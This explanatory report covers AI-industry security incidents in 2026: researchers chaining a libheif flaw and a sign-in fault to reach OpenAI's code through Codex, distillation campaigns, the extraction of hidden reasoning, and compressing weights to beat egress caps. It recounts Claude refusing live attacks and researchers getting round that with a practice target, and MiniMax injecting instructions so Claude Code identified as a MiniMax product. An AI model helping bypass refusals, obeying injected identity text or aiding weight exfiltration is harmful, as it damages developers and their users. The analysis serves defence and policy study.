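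The restrictions also kept out people who could have used the time well. CISA started late, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access in June after a US export order. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers kept theirs, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. Adding more defenders would have made another leak more likely, but a public agency responsible for protecting thousands of other organisations might justify that risk better than a fortieth company would.

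Any head start was also temporary, because other developers were catching up. By August, the security commentary considered GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5 and complained that it was circulating freely while Mythos 5 was still invitation-only. If this one writer's assessment is right, Glasswing's members had about four months to fix their software before an equally capable model was available without Anthropic's permission.

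## How researchers reached OpenAI's private code in 2026

In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a start-up that sells security testing, used Claude to get from OpenAI's public user forum into its private code. They used two of Anthropic's commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and didn't need Mythos. The researchers were looking for flaws at leading AI companies, and they told OpenAI about this one the same day.

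*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that sources told the Wall Street Journal the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", or unpublished training methods.

### From the forum to the code

The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used open-source program for discussion sites, and members can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) explain that they chose the forum because they suspected that anyone who controlled it could use the shared sign-in to get into OpenAI's other services.

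On 23 July the researchers began studying how Discourse handles uploaded pictures. Discourse passes one common photo format to libheif, a free image-reading library. They gave Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse software and asked it to check the library for security problems, and the model found that some fixes were missing.

The library's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier but had not marked the change as a security fix. Discourse got its copy of the library from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Debian's maintainers keep programs at older, stable versions and copy in only the important fixes, so they could easily overlook one that was not labelled as important. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, established from the official advisories that the flaw entered a public catalogue on 19 May 2026. Debian was still supplying the faulty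 version in July.

The library flaw gave the researchers control of a discussion forum that held little valuable data. A second fault, in OpenAI's own sign-in system, let them go further. A website that accepts another company's accounts should receive only confirmation of who its visitors are, not credentials that work elsewhere. OpenAI had configured its system so that whoever controlled the forum could also enter the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there. Those people included OpenAI employees and, as Bradbury (2026) points out in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, potentially a large number of ordinary users.

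One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to the company's private GitHub repositories. The researchers didn't have to break into GitHub because Codex already had permission to work there on the employee's behalf. They told Codex to open a harmless pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if someone accepts it. They chose this as proof of access to avoid reading anything sensitive.

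The repository was a monorepo, which holds the code for many projects. The researchers' pull request was number 1,186,742, which gives some idea of how much work passes through the repository. Keeping so much code in one place makes engineers' work easier, but a single stolen account may then expose far more than its owner's projects.

The central claim is well supported, although Hacktron sells protection against this kind of attack and so has a commercial interest in a dramatic story. OpenAI confirmed the fault, paid for the report and asked the researchers to remove the link to the pull request from their write-up. It is less certain how much of the code the researchers could have copied, because they didn't try.

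### June or July?

Deutscher dates the first version of the attack to 23 June and the report to OpenAI to 24 June, but the researchers' own dates, 23 to 25 July, are almost certainly right. The attack depended on Opus 5, which Anthropic released on the evening of 24 July, according to Trent (2026) in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*. The researchers also mention that Discourse replied on Sunday the 26th, and in 2026 the 26th was a Sunday in July but a Friday in June. OpenAI announced on 27 July that its developer forum was back, so it had presumably taken the forum offline the weekend before.

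### How OpenAI responded

The researchers took control of the forum between 5 and 6 a.m. UTC on Saturday 25 July. About three hours later, they sent OpenAI a report through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI confirmed at 10:49 p.m. that it had fixed its side of the problem, roughly 14 hours after the report and 17 or 18 hours after the takeover.

They entered the employee's account only after sending that first report, between 1:30 and 3:30 p.m. They then added the pull request to the report, contacted friends at OpenAI on X, and stopped testing.

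It's debatable whether the researchers should have gone that far. OpenAI had already been told of the danger, and the account belonged to a real person who had not agreed to the test. But nobody could treat a pull request in the main code repository as a minor matter, the way a company might treat a report about a compromised help forum. The friends on X suggest that the researchers were worried about being overlooked on a Saturday.

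Discourse had its own fix ready by Monday. It also began isolating the software that processes images, so that a future flaw there would be less likely to give an attacker the whole server.

CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI responded promptly and paid the researchers. OpenAI paid them $6,500 on 1 September, commenting that the money was for the fault in its own sign-in system and that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. OpenAI had invited people to look for faults like the one in its sign-in system, but not to break into the forum to reach them, so the usual description of the three as invited researchers is only partly right.

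OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account of the intrusion. That August and September, its *Security* news page had posts about the Hugging Face incident and a distillation campaign, but apparently none about Hacktron.

### Did anyone else use the route?

Neither OpenAI nor Hacktron appears to have said whether anyone else got in this way. OpenAI could have searched its records for employee accounts accessed from unfamiliar places, and may well have done so, but it has not announced a result.

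Some concern is reasonable. The library flaw had been in a public catalogue for more than two months, and the repair had been visible in the library's code for much longer, so anyone who compared the old and new versions could have found the flaw. It's also unclear how long the sign-in fault had existed. An intruder who wanted the code would have copied it quietly instead of opening a pull request.

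However, an intruder had to find both faults and realize they could be combined, and Opus 4.8 had failed to produce a reliable attack on the first. No one has traced any publicly leaked OpenAI code to this route, though a rival company or a state would keep stolen code secret.

Nobody has reported that the researchers or anyone else reached model weights. OpenAI protects the weights separately, and the Hacktron case didn't test those protections.

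### The theft from OpenAI's internal forum in 2023

OpenAI had already lost secrets through a discussion forum in 2023, when an intruder breached its internal messaging system. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder took details from employees' discussions of OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models.

Code shows what a company built, but in conversations like these, engineers also explain why a method works and which alternatives failed. A competitor could save months by learning which experiments to skip.

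Executives told staff and the board about the theft in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. According to the newspaper, they reasoned that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

Some employees were less sure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems, later sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information, but he called the dismissal politically motivated. The company said his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

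OpenAI had respectable reasons for not publicly announcing the breach. American laws on reporting breaches mostly concern personal data, and an announcement could not have recovered the stolen ideas. It might also have encouraged other intruders.

The reasons for not telling the FBI are much weaker. OpenAI based its decision on who it believed the intruder was, which the FBI was better placed to check. A private individual can also sell stolen material to a government. OpenAI could have reported the intrusion to the authorities without telling the public.

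The public learned of the 2023 theft about 15 months after the staff did. In the Hacktron case the delay was seven weeks, but the researchers published the news, so the shorter delay doesn't show that OpenAI had become more open.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI* summarises a Reuters investigation from November 2026 in which five sources described warnings about internal access to the company's code, research documents and tools, some made before ChatGPT launched. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems.

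### Keeping public systems apart from internal ones

A company can reasonably accept some risk on a help forum, provided that someone who breaks into it cannot reach other systems. OpenAI's forum had to accept uploads from strangers and ran on another organisation's software, so the company would have been wise to assume that somebody would eventually take it over.

Trent argues that OpenAI should not let forum accounts open ChatGPT, Codex or GitHub, and that the forum was only one example of the problem with the shared sign-in. Any other service that used the sign-in in the same way could have exposed the same accounts, so replacing Discourse with a better forum would have fixed very little.

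The simplest form of separation is to give employees one account for work and another for public sites. This is a nuisance for staff who answer questions on the forum every day, and some would probably forget which account they were using. Alternatively, a company can keep the shared sign-in but require fresh proof of identity, such as a physical security key, before an account can open anything internal. This would stop an intruder who came in through the forum.

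Coding assistants make this separation more important. Before they existed, an intruder who took over an employee's chatbot account would have found old conversations. The employee's Codex account could act inside the company's code, and rootxharsh and colleagues note that people also connect such accounts to email and to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Each connection makes the assistant more useful but also gives a thief access to more. OpenAI could limit an assistant to the projects its user is working on that week. This would have reduced the exposure even with the sign-in fault.

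### What Claude changed

Over several sessions, Opus 4.8 could not produce an attack that worked reliably against Discourse's normal configuration. After Anthropic released Opus 5, the researchers gave it the same problem, and according to Trent it had a working attack in about three hours. They adapted the attack to the kind of computer the forum used and had control of the forum by the next morning.

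This comparison of the two models is striking but informal. It involved one team working on one problem, and the team had learned a good deal about the problem while Opus 4.8 was failing at it. Nobody measured how long the researchers would have taken unaided. Cornelißen says the work took hours instead of days, while Trent thinks such work used to take a specialist weeks.

The researchers still made the important decisions. They chose OpenAI, suspected the sign-in system, built the test environment and recognised what the second fault would give them. Claude refused to write attacks on live systems, so they had it work on a practice target instead. The refusal had little effect on the outcome, because Claude could not tell where they would use the finished code.

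Hacktron went on to trace the same library through products from Slack, Meta, GitHub and others. Trent puts the model charges for that wider campaign at under $3,000, not counting the salaries of three experts. The attack on OpenAI took less than 72 hours, so its duration and computing costs were not far from the several days and $1,000 that RAND's researchers allow the weakest class of attacker. The remaining difference was skill, part of which came from the model.

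Faster attacks make slow repairs more dangerous. If a company takes 14 days to fix a publicly known flaw, attackers who need 30 days to work out how to use it will be too late, but those who need only one day will have 13 days to attack. The forum's software was still unrepaired 67 days after the flaw entered the public catalogue, so even a fairly slow attacker would have had time.

Installing every update immediately doesn't fully solve the problem, because updates can break software, and the malicious versions of LiteLLM spread through systems that installed new releases automatically. But defenders can use the same models. Opus 4.8 found the missing fixes when the researchers simply asked it to inspect the library, and Discourse, Debian or OpenAI could have done the same earlier. Finding the gap was the easier half of the work, since the weaker model managed it.

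Companies could also get better at noticing attempts. According to Trent, Hacktron sent thousands of malformed images to various companies during the wider campaign, crashing some of the programs that read them, and only Shopify noticed. A program that reads photographs should rarely crash many times in a row, so repeated crashes would be fairly easy to watch for.

### What the bounty paid for

Three outsiders found the sign-in fault within days, while OpenAI's own reviewers had either missed it or not yet fixed it. Outsiders have the advantage of not knowing how the system is supposed to work. They can notice that the forum leads to the code repository, which an employee may miss by thinking of them as two different teams' responsibilities.

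Trent considers $6,500 far too little for a route into the company's main repository. He quotes Theo Jaffee, who suggested that the same discovery might have sold for a thousand times as much, or even $100 million, to a buyer who wanted the code. Those numbers are guesses, and a bounty doesn't need to match them, because most researchers would not sell to a thief at any price. But it does need to pay enough to justify the time an honest expert spends searching. Hacktron also gained a lot of publicity, which is worth more to a security start-up than to a researcher working alone.

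OpenAI may have excluded the forum because Discourse hosted it, and OpenAI felt unable to let strangers attack another company's servers. But the rule kept only honest researchers away from the first half of the route. OpenAI could avoid this by running a copy of the forum on its own servers, with invented users and the real sign-in system, and inviting people to break into the copy.

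## Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a company acquire some of a rival model's abilities without breaking into the rival's systems. Developers also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, often through accounts they were not entitled to hold.

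The developers' main barrier is their terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. The contract can't stop anyone from saving an answer, so the developers also have to find the customers who break it.

### From questions to a trained copy

The model that answers is called the teacher, and the model that learns from those answers is called the student. The copier first writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as fixing bugs in Python programs. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. For programming, it can check the answers automatically by running the code. It then trains the student to give the teacher's remaining answers to the same prompts.

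A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Suppose that the teacher answered the prompt x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's answer so far. The loss is close to zero if the student would almost certainly have produced the same answer. The copier adds up the losses for all the saved answers and trains the student to make the total as small as possible.

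If the prompt is "Is 91 prime?", the teacher might answer "7 × 13, so no". For simplicity, this example treats the answer as four tokens: "7", "×", "13" and "so no". Before training, the student might give them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.5 (all the probabilities here are invented). Their product is 0.002, so the loss is −ln 0.002, or about 6.2. After training, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, and the loss about 0.9. The student is now much more likely to factorise 91. After thousands of similar examples, it may be able to factorise numbers that weren't in any of them.

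The copier ends up with a model that behaves like the teacher on the kinds of prompts it collected answers to. It does not get the teacher's weights, architecture or code, and it needs a reasonably good model to start from and the chips to train it. A student trained only on the teacher's programming answers will learn little about medicine, and it will pick up the teacher's programming mistakes along with its skill.

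A copy acquires the original model's safeguards only if the copier asks dangerous questions and keeps the refusals in the training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicit copies are therefore unlikely to have these safeguards. This is plausible, although a copier could add its own safety training.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

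Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the teacher in the example had replied only "no", and the student had given that reply a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7. Almost all of the original 6.2 came from the working. A student that sees only answers can also reduce its loss by learning to say "no" more often, without learning to factorise. Becker (2026) adds in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* that raw reasoning contains dead ends and self-corrections, which a polished answer leaves out.

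DeepSeek demonstrated how well this works in its January 2025 paper on R1, a model that shows its reasoning. DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. A version of the same starting model that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47%.

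OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now hide their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI, for example, offers customers of its API only a summary.

### Recovering parameters through an API

Distillation copies a model's behavior. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a March 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that an API could also reveal some of a model's weights. These weights were in the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

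The internal state is a list of h numbers, and the final layer multiplies it by a table of weights to get the scores. The vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens or more, while h is usually a few thousand, so the scores can vary in far fewer ways than their number suggests. If h were 2, anyone with two different lists of scores could produce every other list by mixing them. An outsider who collects enough lists can work out h by counting how many are independent. The same lists reveal the table of weights, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

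Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The hidden dimension, h, was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also recovered h for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then widely used, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

That is very cheap, but the final layer is a small part of a large model. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI has published, a table of this kind holds about 618 million of the 175 billion parameters, or 0.35%, which is not enough to run a model. Still, knowing a model's width helps a competitor estimate its size, which developers like to keep secret.

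The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. The attack had relied on two features, one that let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token and one that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens. OpenAI stopped the score adjustments from affecting the reported probabilities. The attack no longer worked in its original form, though legitimate developers lost a little flexibility.

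Limits on reported probabilities also make distillation harder, because a student learns more from the teacher's full set of probabilities than from the single token the teacher outputs. But a developer can't withhold the answers themselves from a paying customer.

### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges.

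| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, programming, operating a computer, image recognition |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the traffic. Its conversations could still have been useful, because there were at least 15 times as many as Anthropic's later risk report treated as enough for a successful attack.

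DeepSeek used some of the prompts to have Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, so that the grades could guide the training of another model. It also gave Claude finished responses and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. That reasoning may not match how any model reached the answer, but it is still step-by-step text to train on. Anthropic also found prompts in which DeepSeek requested harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions, and thought DeepSeek probably wanted to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

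Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the three developers went through resellers. These businesses run large networks of accounts with Anthropic and with cloud companies that offer Claude, and replace each account as soon as it is closed. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic's total of 24,000 accounts includes a network like that, some of the people behind the accounts may have had nothing to do with distillation.

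Anthropic expressed high confidence about who was responsible. It had compared internet addresses, details attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. The evidence differed from company to company:

- DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a synchronised pattern. Anthropic traced them to particular researchers.
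- Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff.
- MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

This is fairly specific, and inventing it would be risky for a company because the accused could deny particular points. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check whether it linked accounts to the right researchers. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and used the announcement to argue for US export controls on chips, which it had long supported.

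Its most ambitious claim is that these developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Traffic records can show what a company asked for, but not how much the answers helped. Measuring that would require comparing models trained with and without the answers.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could close the accounts but could not retrieve the answers MiniMax had already saved.

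### The US government's case against six companies

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract American models' abilities, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 allegedly benefited from Claude's answers.

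In a joint advisory on distillation published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The agencies described how the companies kept their access. Software switched routes when a developer blocked one, and tested answer quality in case the developer had started to degrade it. Teams of programmers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, which made the answers cheaper. MiniMax even hid instructions in Claude Code's input to try to make it treat itself as a MiniMax product.

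The advisory is much less informative about attribution. Its attribution section mostly lists companies, the models they copied and when they did so, with little about how the agencies linked them. Intelligence agencies often have to protect their sources, and they may have evidence that Anthropic lacked. Still, readers have to take more on trust than with Anthropic's announcement.

Some of the details also raise doubts. The agencies listed models that DeepSeek had used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which might explain part of the list, but the dates as printed can't all be right. The models Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had given away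 under a permissive licence, so it is hard to see what was malicious about using it.

The agencies had a stronger case when they criticised the $5.6 million often quoted as the cost of training V3, because that sum leaves out the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek itself had said in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

### The replies from China

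The Chinese government has responded more prominently than the companies. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that the government rejected the July accusation against Moonshot and said China's AI sector had progressed independently. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that, after the September advisory, the commerce ministry said the charges had no basis in fact or law. None of the six companies appears to have published a detailed rebuttal.

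Independent researchers objected too. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quoted some who pointed to the lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled the model, and others who pointed to its technical innovations. The innovations don't rule out distillation, because a company can invent a better way to train a model and also train it on Claude's answers. The objection about evidence was stronger, because the government had made a claim about a particular model without showing how it knew.

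Two days after the advisory, Anthropic made a different accusation, that Chinese developers had passed their own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Some of those questions contained sensitive military and government information. If this is true, the customers lost the most, because companies they trusted sent their questions to a foreign competitor.

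Such diversion would also help distillation, because real customers ask more varied and realistic questions than a copier could easily invent.

### Hidden reasoning that outsiders could read

Hiding a model's reasoning takes more than leaving it off the screen. The model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, and developers often have the customer's software store it between turns. They encrypt it first so that only their own servers can read it.

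In July, people used a weakness in this arrangement to read the reasoning of OpenAI's models. They copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and got a model in another to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explained that the servers had decrypted the reasoning for someone who should not have seen it, and stressed that nobody had broken the encryption or entered a database.

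OpenAI noticed a little of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. With so few prompts per user, a limit on prompts per account would not have helped, and OpenAI could recognise the campaign only by looking across accounts.

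OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was related. It published no technical evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

In August researchers led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, in Germany, reported that they had used the same weakness to recover hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, published by Snyk, a security company that took part, warned that the method could also expose passwords and personal details in the records of AI agents. For example, an agent that reads a user's email may write part of it into its reasoning, and someone who later gets hold of the encrypted record could read that part.

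The three developers introduced fixes, but OpenAI's was incomplete. That same month, researchers at Xint, a company that searches for software flaws, found another way to get at the reasoning through compaction, a feature that shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. OpenAI encrypts the shortened version too. Becker explains that OpenAI had blocked the route described by the Tübingen group, but compaction could still carry reasoning out of the place where it belonged.

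OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Mascellino (2026) reported the flaw four days later in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Xint said the flaw allowed large-scale distillation, but its demonstration used small puzzles, and nobody has publicly reported a campaign that relied on the flaw. Such a campaign was possible, since the flaw stayed open for about two months after Xint found it.

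### What the defences cost honest users

Identity checks make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. People who can't easily produce a company's paperwork also use these routes. A student or independent researcher may have to wait for approval or go without access, while a reseller with 20,000 accounts can spread the expense of getting past the checks over many customers.

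To find coordinated accounts, a developer looks for similar requests from many accounts. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt is unremarkable on its own, but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of accounts. To detect this pattern, the developer must analyse customers' prompts and sometimes keep them, even though some customers would prefer that it didn't.

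Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose 1,000 accounts in a million belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 900 distillers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones, a ratio of about 1 to 11. Companies that test models or process large batches of documents also send repetitive requests, so they would probably be wrongly flagged more often than other customers. The agencies advised developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, but an honest business that has just switched suppliers might do the same.

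False alarms matter more if the developer reacts in secret. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less valuable. An honest customer whose account is closed knows that something is wrong and can complain, but one who receives subtly worse answers may pay for them, rely on them and never find out why the work went badly. A developer that uses this approach should therefore be very sure about whom it suspects. Anthropic said it was working on safeguards of this general kind that would not make the service worse for legitimate customers, but it did not explain how it would distinguish those customers from distillers.

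Hiding a model's reasoning affects everyone. When an agent deletes the wrong file, a summary of its reasoning may omit the step that would explain the mistake to the programmer. Outside researchers also lose a way to check the reasoning for anything worrying. For part of 2026 the reasoning did not stay hidden, which made these losses harder to justify.

Regional limits are the least selective measure. Anthropic's limits exclude honest programmers in China and engineers at Chinese companies' offices abroad. Those determined to use Claude go through resellers, and their ordinary questions help hide the distillers' questions. Opening the service to everyone in China would remove some of that cover, but it would also make access much easier for the developers Anthropic accuses of distillation. Anthropic also keeps the restriction for national security reasons, so it is unlikely to judge the policy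 only by its effect on distillation.

These measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but no combination of them can prevent it while the model is on sale. Slowing distillation has some value for a model that competitors will match within months.

### Is it theft?

American officials call this copying theft, and the Chinese government says the charge has no legal basis, but the law is less clear than either side suggests.

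The simplest claim is breach of contract. Whoever opened the accounts accepted terms that forbade this use, and Anthropic says the campaigns also violated its regional restrictions. To win damages, Anthropic would have to prove which company was behind the accounts, get a court with jurisdiction over that company to hear the case, and show how much it lost. A developer that bought saved answers from a reseller might not have accepted any terms. In practice, the terms mostly let a company close an account without having to argue about it.

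Copyright offers developers less protection. OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights it has in the answers, so OpenAI has little claim against someone who copies them. As with the weights, it is also unclear whether the answers have a human author.

Trade-secret law depends more on how the copier behaved. The federal statute expressly permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works, and a defendant would say that questioning a model counts. The model's ordinary answers are hardly secret, since any subscriber can get them. But the statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, and opening accounts under false names looks a lot like misrepresentation.

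An American appeals court considered a similar problem in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could view each quote, but the court held that copying so much of the underlying database could amount to misappropriation. A developer would rely on that ruling. It would have a stronger case over the model's hidden reasoning, because it had encrypted that material and a copier would have had to get around the encryption. No court appears to have applied the statute to the distillation of a language model.

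The moral objection to the developers' complaint is that they trained their own models on books, articles and code whose authors had mostly not agreed to it, and defended this as learning. If a developer may train a model on a novel without permission, it is awkward for that developer to object when someone else trains a model on its model's answers, especially as the distiller usually paid for them. Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's February accusation within a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

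Developers can reply that lying about one's identity to obtain a service is wrong, whatever one thinks of training on the results. They can also argue, less convincingly, that a distiller makes a direct substitute for the product it copied and that a chatbot trained on novels is not a direct substitute for novels, though many novelists would dispute that.

A lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic shows how a court might separate training on data from how the data was obtained. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books it had bought, but could not lawfully build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. By the same logic, MiniMax might be free to train a model on Claude's answers and still be liable for how it obtained them. Anthropic would then have a claim over the fraudulent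 accounts, but no general right to stop other models from learning what Claude can do.

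## Limiting what can leave the network

A developer sells its model's answers, so it has to let them leave its network. The weights are easier to hold back, since they are far larger than anything a customer needs to receive. If the developer lets only a little data out each day, a thief who has reached the weights needs a long time to copy them out, which gives the developer time to find the thief.

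### The arithmetic of a daily cap

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it out of the network would take about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, but 20 days under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day.

A service that sends out only text can operate under such a cap. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an average user receives ten pages of text a day. That comes to 30 kilobytes, so 100 gigabytes a day would be enough for about 3.3 million users. A service with 100 million users would send out 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the weights, so its developer would have to cap each group of servers separately. An intruder who controlled one group could then send out only that group's allowance.

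Pictures, sound and video use up the allowance much faster. If each user also received one image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video a day, 100 gigabytes would cover fewer than 90 people. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the software that produces the other media, so that the machines holding the model's weights would need to send out only text.

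Developers more often restrict where data can go than how much of it can leave. In 2024, OpenAI described blocking outbound traffic by default, and Dataconomy (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had also moved proprietary technology onto offline computers. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default during a security drive that began in April 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Fortune (2026) described this as cutting off most outbound internet traffic.

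These rules stop an intruder from sending the weights straight to their own computer. But the servers that answer customers must be able to send them data, so a thief could open an account and receive the weights that way. A cap on outgoing data limits this route too. Brown and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a minimal cap in 2024. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights, but it did not publish the limit, so outsiders can't work out how many days it would delay a theft.

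### Compressing the weights before stealing them

The 20-day estimate holds only if the thief takes the whole file. Developers often compress models to a half or a quarter of their size to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress the weights further, because the compressed model does not have to run quickly. They can shrink it until it barely works, send the smaller file out of the network and repair the model afterward.

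Brown and colleagues tested this on open-weight models. Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups and finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. It stores each group as the number of the closest codebook entry, which takes far fewer bits, and then compresses the remaining error the same way, one to four times. The thief rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook, then repairs the model by training it on ordinary text and, for a chatbot, sample conversations.

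The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model made by Alibaba. The researchers reduced its weights from 16 bits each to 1.15, which makes the file about 14 times smaller (the paper rounds this up to 16). They then repaired the compressed model using a billion tokens of text, about one seven-thousandth of what Alibaba had used to train the original. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression. When a leading conventional method compressed the model to the same size, it scored no better than chance. A model with random weights also scored no better than chance after the same repair, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

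The repaired model was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, giving the correct next token about a third less probability on average than the original did. The paper describes the loss of quality as minimal, which understates it.

A larger model, Qwen2-7B, lost much more. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight, and at 3 bits it reached 65.5%, no better than the conventional method. The researchers had repaired it with only a twentieth as much text, so a thief who used more might do better. They also suggest that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could shrink 160 times, to 0.1 bits per weight. But they measured only how close the compressed weights were to the originals and did not run a full evaluation. Even a small average error could ruin a model if it affects the weights that matter most.

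The table applies these figures to the trillion-parameter model. Nobody has shown that a model of that size would survive the last two rows.

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 100 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (uncompressed) | 2,000 GB | 27 minutes | 20 days |
| 4 (common for running models) | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 5 days |
| 1.15 (worked on Qwen2-1.5B) | 144 GB | 2 minutes | 1.4 days |
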